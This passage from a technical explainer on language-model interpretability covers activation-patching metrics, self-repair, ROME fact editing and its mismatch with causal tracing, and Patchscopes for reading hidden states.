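- KL divergence: D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The KL divergence D is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so the third measure shows how much closer the patch brings the whole output distribution to that of the clean run.

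These measures can rank the same patches differently. Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens, with these invented logits:

| Run | Paris | Rome | the | P(Paris) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.867 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.063 | −2 |
| Patch A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.114 | 1 |

Patch A does far better than patch B when the effect is measured by probability (0.27 against 0.05), and it also does better by KL divergence (1.39 against 0.54). But patch B does better by logit difference (0.50 against 0.33). Patch A promotes "Paris", while patch B only suppresses "Rome" and leaves "the" as the most likely token.

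Zhang and Nanda still prefer logit difference. It is unaffected by components that raise the scores of all plausible answers equally, and it can reveal components that work against the right answer. Probability often can't reveal these because it can't fall below zero. For example, GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the score of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, so a harmful patch could barely lower it further. Both heads were then detectable with logit difference but not with probability.

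Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. With logit difference, as patch B illustrates, any patch that disrupts the model enough to weaken the wrong answer looks like a partial recovery of the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of both answers separately.

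For facts, the choice of measure affects how much the last subject token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided them by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the last subject token has a smaller total effect than the middle subject tokens. Swapping tokens instead of adding noise therefore weakens the evidence for particular layers but strengthens the evidence for the last subject token by either measure. Meng and colleagues used noise and probability, which gives a result between these two.

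### Why a window of layers gives a sharper peak

If the MLP layers in a window contributed independently, the sum of their separate effects would be about the same as the effect of restoring them together. Zhang and Nanda tested this with noise as the corruption and probability as the measure. Restoring 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

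One reason for the difference is that later layers depend on earlier ones. If a researcher restores only the MLP output of layer 15, the MLP in layer 16 still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds its own corrupted output. Restoring both outputs prevents this. The layers may also carry out a computation together that none of them can do alone.

The probability scale also contributes to the gap. If a model choosing between two answers has a logit difference of −4 after corruption, it gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. If each of two layers adds 2 to the difference, restoring either one raises the probability by about 10 points, while restoring both raises it by 48. This can't explain the whole gap, since Zhang and Nanda typically found peaks at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects across combinations of measures, corruptions and window sizes. They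 recommend starting with single layers and restoring windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

### Restoring a state or damaging it

Causal tracing tests whether a restored state is sufficient to bring back the answer. Writing a corrupted state into a clean run instead tests whether the clean state is necessary. Researchers call the first method "denoising" and the second "noising", even when no random noise is involved.

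Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each carry "Seattle" to the end of the prompt, and either one is enough for the right answer. In a corrupted run both heads fail, and restoring A brings the answer back, which makes A look decisive. But damaging A in a clean run changes nothing, because B still works, so A looks irrelevant.

If the answer requires both heads, the results reverse. Restoring A alone does not recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, but damaging A in a clean run is enough to lose it. Causal tracing may therefore miss an essential component.

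Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a formula for the disagreement. Let Y be the score for the right answer:

effect of damaging A = effect of restoring A + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(A restored) − Y(A damaged) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction measures how much A's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either head alone is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the model needs both.

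Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both kinds of experiment to see how often this matters. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) for a task on singular and plural verbs, because the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. For the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced them with unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the name task was only 0.15.

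They also prove an upper limit on the size of the interaction. This limit rises with the distance between the clean and corrupted states and with the curvature of the function that the later layers compute. If that function is linear between the two states, the interaction is zero. Noise strong enough for causal tracing probably moves the states a long way, so the results from the two directions could differ more. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested changes of wording and did not measure this for noise.

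Restoring leaves out the interaction, which can also be a drawback. In the name task, it gave scores near zero to heads that detect repeated names, because they matter only when other heads are working too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines restoring and damaging. It classifies a connection as one of several alternatives if only restoring reveals it, as jointly necessary if only damaging reveals it, and as additive if both do. In GPT-2 small, the alternatives almost always came from heads with the same function, while the jointly necessary connections tended to come from heads with different functions.

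### Self-repair

In real language models, damaging one component often reduces performance less than expected, because later components offset part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. Then they measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original top answer.

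After the damage, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. So damaging an attention layer that directly contributes 1.0 to the answer's logit might lower the final logit by only 0.3. Studies of factual recall that knock out attention or sever MLPs also damage components, so the effects they measure may be underestimates.

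Self-repair is less regular in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. For many heads in later layers, the model made up for part of the loss on average, but how much it made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalization. The model rescales the residual stream before computing its output, and removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains.

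Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposing components behind "repair" were active all along, rather than reacting to damage. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons step by step, until it matched the signal for the opposite statement. The contributions of later units changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal fails should show a jump. Of 81 units tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these moved against the signal. In this task, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

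Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected units linked to words for truth and falsity, so their account may not cover all self-repair. If it is right, though, a small effect from damage could mean that the model has a second route to the answer, or that a component that was suppressing the answer now suppresses it less. The two-head example describes only the first case.

True backups do exist, and testing one component at a time is a poor way to find them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to recover the eight known backup heads for the name task among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking the heads by the effect of damaging each one alone gave a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main name movers were removed raised the score to 0.94.

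### Recommended practice

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with another whenever a suitable one exists, using noise only when none does, and measuring logit difference. They also suggest corrupting different words of the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers should compute several measures, which takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. For the Space Needle, researchers would choose another landmark with the same number of tokens and report the logits of both landmarks' cities.

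Research from 2025 and 2026 mainly changes the advice on testing one component in one direction. Chen and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring and by damaging, and selecting about the same number of connections each way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction, because a large interaction suggests that a component's score depends on the rest of the model. Ahmad and colleagues' results are a reason to vary the strength of the damage, because replacing a signal with zero, an average or a value from another prompt removes a different amount of it on each prompt.

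*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* proposes testing pairs of components directly, by changing an earlier component and then measuring the effect of a later one again. In the name task, changing an S-inhibition head altered the effect of a name mover, whose output was held fixed, by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The measured effect of a single component can therefore stay nearly the same when another component changes, even though the rankings by restoring and damaging often disagree. Most of these newer tests used GPT-2 small and tasks about names, numbers or grammar, so the size of these interactions in factual recall is much less certain.

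## Does causal tracing show which weights store a fact?

Causal tracing changes hidden states and layer outputs but not weights, so it does not directly show which weights store a fact. Even if the MLP outputs at "Needle" carry the fact, the weights that compute them may not store it, because the outputs also depend on the MLPs' inputs. A layer that only reformats what earlier layers supplied could restore the answer just as well.

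Meng and colleagues tested whether middle MLP layers store facts by changing their weights. If one of these layers stores facts about the Space Needle, editing that layer alone should be able to make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris without changing where it says other landmarks are.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second weight matrix of one MLP, W₂. This matrix receives a vector of neuron values, k = σ(W₁ γ(h + a)), and the MLP's output is W₂k. Meng and colleagues treat W₂ as a lookup table in which k is a key that identifies the subject, and W₂k is the value, meaning the information that the layer adds about it. To insert a new fact, they choose a key k\* and a value v\*, and replace W₂ with

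Ŵ = W₂ + (v\* − W₂k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how the entries of typical keys vary together. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator cancels. For any other key k, the edit shifts the output by the vector (v\* − W₂k\*) multiplied by the fraction (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*). This fraction is close to zero when k has little in common with k\*, so the edit should barely change the outputs for most other subjects.

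The key for the Space Needle is the average of the neuron values at the name's last token, taken over 50 short random texts placed before the name. The value is a vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris" when the vector replaces the MLP's output at "Needle". A penalty keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

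Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, one edit at a time, in GPT-2 XL. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the true one after the edit, for the edited prompt and for paraphrases of it. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for prompts about similar subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unharmed |
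|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either damaged the model's knowledge of similar subjects or failed to carry over to paraphrases, while ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, much as it had before the edit.

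Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the peaks in the causal traces. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs at the early site store the facts.

But the value v\* comes from a search for any vector that makes the model output "Paris". A successful edit shows that the MLP output at this site can control the answer, which causal tracing had already suggested, but not that the layer stored "Seattle" before the edit.

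Edited facts also behave differently from learned ones. Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction, so a new location for the Space Needle doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Benz and colleagues used the logit lens to follow one edit through the layers of GPT-2 XL. For "Elon Musk was born in", the unedited model had no token linked to South Africa among its top ten until layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. Editing layer 7, which causal tracing picked for this fact, gave a similar result. This is a single example, but it is what we would expect if v\* pushes the output toward a word instead of imitating the way the model stores its own facts.

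A failed edit can be equally uninformative. When Benz and colleagues edited a model to place China in Antarctica, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. Earlier research had linked such collapses to one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, which make the denominator in the ROME formula abnormal and the update enormous. The collapse therefore has nothing to do with where the model stores China's continent.

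### Comparing edits and traces fact by fact

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits succeed most in the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effects. Hase and colleagues asked whether this also holds for individual facts. Suppose one fact has its largest tracing effect at layer 5 and another at layer 17. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works best there, an edit at layer 5 should succeed better for the first fact than for the second, and an edit at layer 17 should succeed better for the second.

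They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, but many of these facts had their largest tracing effects elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues edited each fact separately at nine different layers and scored the edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 80% would score 0.78/0.98, or about 0.80. For the tracing effect, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers and took the largest recovery at any token, as a fraction of the probability lost to noise.

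At layer 6, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so edits there worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. When Hase and colleagues used regression to predict edit success, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure is probably just the gap between that layer and the others. When nearly every edit succeeds, the tracing effect has little variance left to explain. However, the link between tracing effect and edit success was also weak where success varied more. Layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variance in how well ROME edits carried over to paraphrases, and adding the tracing effect raised this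 to 30.3%. For fine-tuning a single layer, scored on the edited prompt, the two figures were 75.6% and 75.8%.

Another possible explanation is that facts are so spread out that any edit affects part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Even for these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance only from 92.7% to 92.9%. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

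### Four other editing tasks

Replacing a fact may be the wrong test, because causal tracing restores a true answer while ROME inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four tasks that more closely resemble causal tracing. The table uses the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain as its example. The last column shows how much more variance the tracing effect explained beyond layer choice, for whichever of four editing methods showed the largest gain.

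| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

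The Fact Erasure result is the strongest evidence against the claim that causal tracing finds the weights that store a fact. If it did, it should help to choose where to remove the fact, but it barely helped.

Only Fact Forcing showed a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME the gain was 0.3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the exception to the noise in the input, after ruling out two other explanations. Amplification and erasure gave similar results, so it doesn't matter whether the edit raises or lowers a probability. Injection, reversal and amplification also gave similar results, so the choice of target word doesn't matter much either. The explanation based on noise makes sense because the edited weights in Fact Forcing have to supply information about a subject that the model can't read, as a restored state does in causal tracing. Even so, choosing an early-to-middle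 layer for every fact worked better than following the traces.

Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing can show where hidden states carry factual information during a run, but they consider where to change the weights a different question. They suggest that an edit can override information that the model adds at other layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

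This is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If that is true, edits should succeed in all of these layers, whichever of them holds the original fact. The editing results are therefore compatible with the conjecture, but they can't show where a particular fact is stored. The two papers disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Both cite research by Zhao and colleagues (2021) on reordering layers, one as evidence that it makes little difference and the other as evidence that it badly damages the model.

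### The best layer for editing

Later studies suggest that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using a more stable version of ROME. They tried every layer for each fact and compared the best one with a single layer used for the whole dataset. The difference was not statistically significant in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it was small in most of the others.

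The fixed layer had its worst results on WikiBio, a set of biographical facts. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy on the edited prompt was 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, 0.826 with the fixed layer, and 0.689 with a layer chosen by causal tracing. The figures for Gemma3-12B were 0.930, 0.854 and 0.682. Datta and colleagues picked these fixed layers using the test data, which slightly inflates their accuracy, but layers picked using other datasets also worked well on new facts.

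Park and Jo compared average tracing effects with average edit success across the layers of two diffusion language models. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effects had faded. The LLaDA result is consistent with the results for GPT-J, because average tracing effects and edit success can be high in the same layers even if causal tracing can't predict which facts are easiest to edit in a given layer.

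### Editing in random places

A successful edit would be stronger evidence of where a fact is stored if equally careful edits elsewhere failed. Wang and Veitch (2025) ran this comparison in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, though they studied truthfulness, a general behavior, rather than a single fact. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

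An earlier method used probes to select 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, then added a fixed vector to each head's output, in the direction that separated true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, changing the selected heads clearly worked better than changing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this result showed that the method had located truthfulness.

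They then replaced the fixed vectors with the best edits they could find, training small rank-one updates to prefer true answers and allowing each update to write only through the chosen heads. Edits at the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, but edits at the same random heads were often just as good. Of 24 heads they tested individually, five were as effective, and none of the five had scored well with the probes. The original difference between selected and random heads had come largely from the quality of the edits.

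In the formula that Wang and Veitch use, a single-head edit writes through one head, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, so the edit isn't fully confined to that head. More parts of a model might also be able to shift something as broad as truthfulness than to change the location of one tower without affecting its neighbors. Still, the criticism applies to ROME, because its value vector also comes from an optimization. Wang and Veitch don't require a location to be unique or necessary for a behavior, but they see no useful sense in which the behavior is localized there if a random location works just as well. They therefore consider an edit's success alone to be little or no evidence of localization.

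### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues identified several sets of layers, which they call paths, that can each retrieve a given fact. This helps explain why edits succeed in so many places.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search first finds the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing for the model to answer "German", which is layer 9 in the illustration. It then feeds the name's embedding directly into a later layer and gives the skipped layers states from a run about Bill Gates. If the embedding goes directly into layer 5, the model answers "English", so the jump has skipped something necessary. A jump to layer 4 preserves "German", so layer 4 becomes the first step of the path. From layer 4's output, the longest jump that still works leads to layer 8, and the search continues until the name needs no more processing.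 To look for a second path, the search is run again and continues to the end of the model.

They did this for 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
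| Average depth at which the second path ends | Layer 13.9 | Layer 18.1 |

Two-thirds of the first paths in LLaMA have no gaps, so the claim that retrieval skips layers applies mainly to Qwen. The evidence for redundancy is similar in both models. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path even worked when joined to the end of the other path.

Hochman and colleagues use this to explain the mismatch between tracing and editing. An edit may succeed because it changes a step that the answer depends on, even if the model retrieves the fact from its weights at another step. They didn't edit any weights, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Their paths also consist of whole layers, which include both attention and MLP, so they can't show which of the two supplies the fact.

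Hochman and colleagues grant that the model may never use the second paths without an intervention, and that these paths could be leftovers from training. The depth of these paths also depends partly on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the same name instead of states about someone else, the second paths ended three to four layers later, though their length hardly changed. The search may also miss other paths, because it takes the longest available jump at every step and doesn't try all combinations of layers.

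### Swapping weights instead of hidden states

Patching also makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieved a fact or only passed it on, because overwriting a hidden state erases what earlier layers wrote there. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this by swapping weights instead. They take a model before and after fine-tuning on new facts, then run a prompt mostly with the old weights, using the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens or in chosen components. Each swap changes the next computation without overwriting the hidden states the model has already computed.

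The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B on texts about films. In the main experiment, the texts described 1,000 invented films, each with two real actors picked from a list. They then tested the models with prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

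Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt gave nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at those two places gave almost none. Depending on the model and the sentence, one of the two places was sometimes enough by itself. The facts can therefore enter the computation in two ways:

- **Enrichment:** the fine-tuned weights add the co-star to the hidden states at the first actor's name, and the old weights can extract it from there.
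- **Recall:** the old weights process the name without any knowledge of the film, and the fine-tuned weights supply the co-star at the last token.

Enrichment matches the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues, but recall doesn't, because it retrieves the fact at the end of the prompt.

Language models trained on "A starred with B" usually don't learn "B starred with A". Nief and colleagues used this to find the components behind recall. They trained one model on both orders and another on only one, so the second model knew the task but not the answers in the tested direction. They then moved weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, they recovered most of the performance by moving the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, along with the matrices there that write attention's output into the residual stream. Moving the MLPs without these matrices reduced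 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

This is more direct evidence about storage than a patched hidden state, because the two models differ only in their weights. It places part of the new knowledge in late layers, including late MLPs. Recall was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. The middle-layer hypothesis therefore fits GPT-2 XL, the model that inspired it, better than it fits the two newer models.

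Facts learned in fine-tuning may not be typical, however. Each of the two places was less effective by itself when the fine-tuning was gentler, and also when Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 real films. In the film experiment, the two places together still recovered nearly everything. The method also needs a version of the model that lacks the fact, so it is hard to apply to facts that models learn during their original training, such as the location of the Space Needle.

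### What remains of the middle-layer claim

The claim that facts sit in middle-layer MLPs combines several claims with different levels of support. The best supported concerns position in the prompt. Causal traces and ROME edits both point to the last subject token, and Hase and colleagues accept this result, though they reject causal tracing as a guide to layers. The recall pathway is an exception, at least for newly taught facts.

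There is also good evidence that MLPs take part in retrieval, but not that they are the only store. Nief and colleagues needed attention weights as well as MLPs to transfer recall, and Choe and colleagues found large effects from early attention in Qwen models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for MLP weights that store facts at the best rate information theory allows, up to a constant factor, and that work inside a transformer. Within transformers, these MLPs need 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions to store the same number of facts. But the paper assumes that language models keep their knowledge in MLPs, and its construction shows only that such storage is possible.

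The restriction to middle layers holds at best on average, and only for some models. In GPT-J, the largest tracing effect occurred at many different depths depending on the fact, and most of the paths in LLaMA and Qwen had several necessary layers. No study here shows that a single middle layer holds a particular fact from a model's original training. To show that, a researcher would have to remove the fact from that layer's weights and find that the model can no longer recall it however the prompt is phrased, while similar edits to other layers leave it intact. If the second paths found by Hochman and colleagues can take over when the first one fails, most facts would fail this test.

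## How does a Patchscope turn a hidden state into words?

Causal tracing does not show whether the hidden state at "Needle" contains "Seattle" or only identifies the tower. A Patchscope examines a state's content more directly by copying the state into a separate prompt written to make the model express that content. Unlike a probe, a Patchscope needs no training and no list of possible answers.

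### Five choices and four steps

Besides the source prompt P, position i and layer l, Ghandeharioun and colleagues define a Patchscope by five choices:

- the target prompt P′, which determines what kind of information the model will express
- the target position i′, usually that of a placeholder such as "x" or "?"
- the mapping function f, which can transform the vector before it goes in
- the target model, which can be the same model or a different one
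- the target layer l′, after which the model continues as usual

The patch is then

h(P′, i′, l′) ← f(h(P, i, l))

In the simplest case, f leaves the vector unchanged and the source and target models are the same. Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate this case with the text "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…", where the aim is to find out what the model has linked the word "It" to. The run has four steps:

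1. The model processes the source prompt, and the researcher saves the state at "It" after layer 4.
2. The researcher applies the mapping function, which changes nothing here.
3. The model processes the target prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" up to the target layer.
4. The researcher overwrites the state at "?" with the saved one, and the model continues from there and generates text.

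The model produces "Patchscopes". After four layers, the state at "It" therefore contains enough information to identify what the pronoun refers to.

### Older methods as special cases

The logit lens is a Patchscope with the last layer as its target and a mapping function that leaves the vector unchanged. The target prompt makes no difference, because no later layer can combine it with the patched state. The tuned lens also targets the last layer, but its mapping function is f(h) = Ah + b, where researchers fit the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this training is meant to bring the result closer to the model's final prediction.

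In causal tracing, the mapping function f also leaves the hidden state unchanged, and the target prompt is the source prompt with noise added to its subject. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also count attention knockout as a Patchscope, with an f that returns zero, but it fits less closely because it sets attention weights to zero rather than hidden states.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues value this notation because it reveals untried combinations, especially those with a new target prompt. They don't present the notation itself as a contribution.

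### Repeating a token

The list of repeated words in the "It" example is a token identity prompt. It consists of a few random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, so the natural continuation is to repeat whatever is in the last position.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the token identity prompt to estimate a model's next-token prediction from hidden states before the last layer. They took 2,000 text samples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and cut them off at random points. They copied the state at the last token into the same layer of the prompt and checked whether the top-ranked next token matched the model's actual top prediction.

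In all four models tested (LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J and Pythia 12B), the Patchscope matched the model's prediction more often than the logit lens and the tuned lens from about layer 10 upwards. The improvement was up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All three methods did poorly in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead, possibly because its mapping had been fitted to 10,000 training examples.

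The comparison is uneven because the two lenses skip the remaining layers and the Patchscope runs them. But the extra computation can't be the whole explanation. In LLaMA2, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also copied states into a prompt of padding tokens and ran the same remaining layers. This was less effective overall than using the token identity prompt.

### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

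A second target prompt gets the model to describe an entity. It begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with "x". The model should then treat the hidden state patched in at "x" as the next name in the list and describe that entity.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave "Diana, Princess of Wales" to Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 40 layers. They copied the state at the last token, "Wales", into the same layer at "x". The descriptions changed as follows:

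| Layer | Generated description | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | A royal title |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | The title "Princess of Wales" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" | The person |

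At first, the state represents little more than the word "Wales". Attention then brings in information from the earlier words, apparently starting with the nearest ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret the layer-4 description as referring to the title "Princess of Wales", though the description fits a queen better. By layer 6, the state represents Diana.

Other names show a similar progression. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and at layer 5 Alexander. For "Will Smith", Vicuna 13B started with the Smithsonian and reached the actor at layer 3, while Pythia started with the gun maker Smith & Wesson. The early descriptions seem to come from completing the last token into a familiar name, which is reasonable when the target prompt doesn't include a first name.

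Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, repeated the Diana example but always patched into the first layer. The target run then had the same number of layers left for every source layer, so differences between the descriptions had to come from the hidden states. The researchers also found that models incorporate the words of a name in reverse order and usually identify the entity in the first half of their layers.

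To measure this on more names, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They compared the descriptions from the first ten layers with short Wikipedia descriptions using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In Vicuna 7B and 13B, the score rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, possibly because of interference from the placeholder. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. Their states may identify them less clearly, or the model may have less information about them to put in a description.

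Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, used a test that requires almost no factual knowledge. They gave Llama 2 7B words that its tokenizer splits into several tokens, and copied the hidden state at the last token into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the whole word.

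Kaplan and colleagues also found that when a word is split into several tokens, the last token attends strongly to the others in layers 1 and 2, and much less in later layers. This fits the suggestion that early attention in Qwen models assembles names rather than storing facts.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, arrived at a similar depth without relying on generated text. They measured how well the hidden states of five models separated mentions of different entities, and found the clearest separation about 20% of the way through the layers. They also ran a Patchscope on Llama 2 13B in which the model had to choose between two names for a patched state. With states from early layers, the model chose the right name about 74% of the time (chance is 50%), and layer 4 gave the best result.

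### Extracting an attribute

The third target prompt states a relation and uses a placeholder for the subject, as in "The largest city in x". Suppose a researcher takes the hidden state at "States" from a text that mentions the United States and replaces the hidden state at "x" with it. If the model can get the country's largest city from that hidden state, it should continue with "New York City".

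Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this in GPT-J on 1,453 cases across 12 relations. Five relations were common sense, such as the color of a fruit, and seven were factual, such as the CEO of a company. The source texts were short Wikipedia passages that mentioned the subject. The researchers used only facts that GPT-J could already produce from an ordinary prompt.

For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on each layer. They averaged the accuracy of both methods over all source layers, and counted the Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for any target layer, which gave it more attempts than the probe. The table shows nine of the 12 relations:

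| Relation | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| CEO of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1% | 48.1% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Outside color of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| Sport a person plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

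The Patchscope was significantly better on the first six relations, and the probe was significantly better only on the last. The other differences, including those for the three relations not shown, were not significant.

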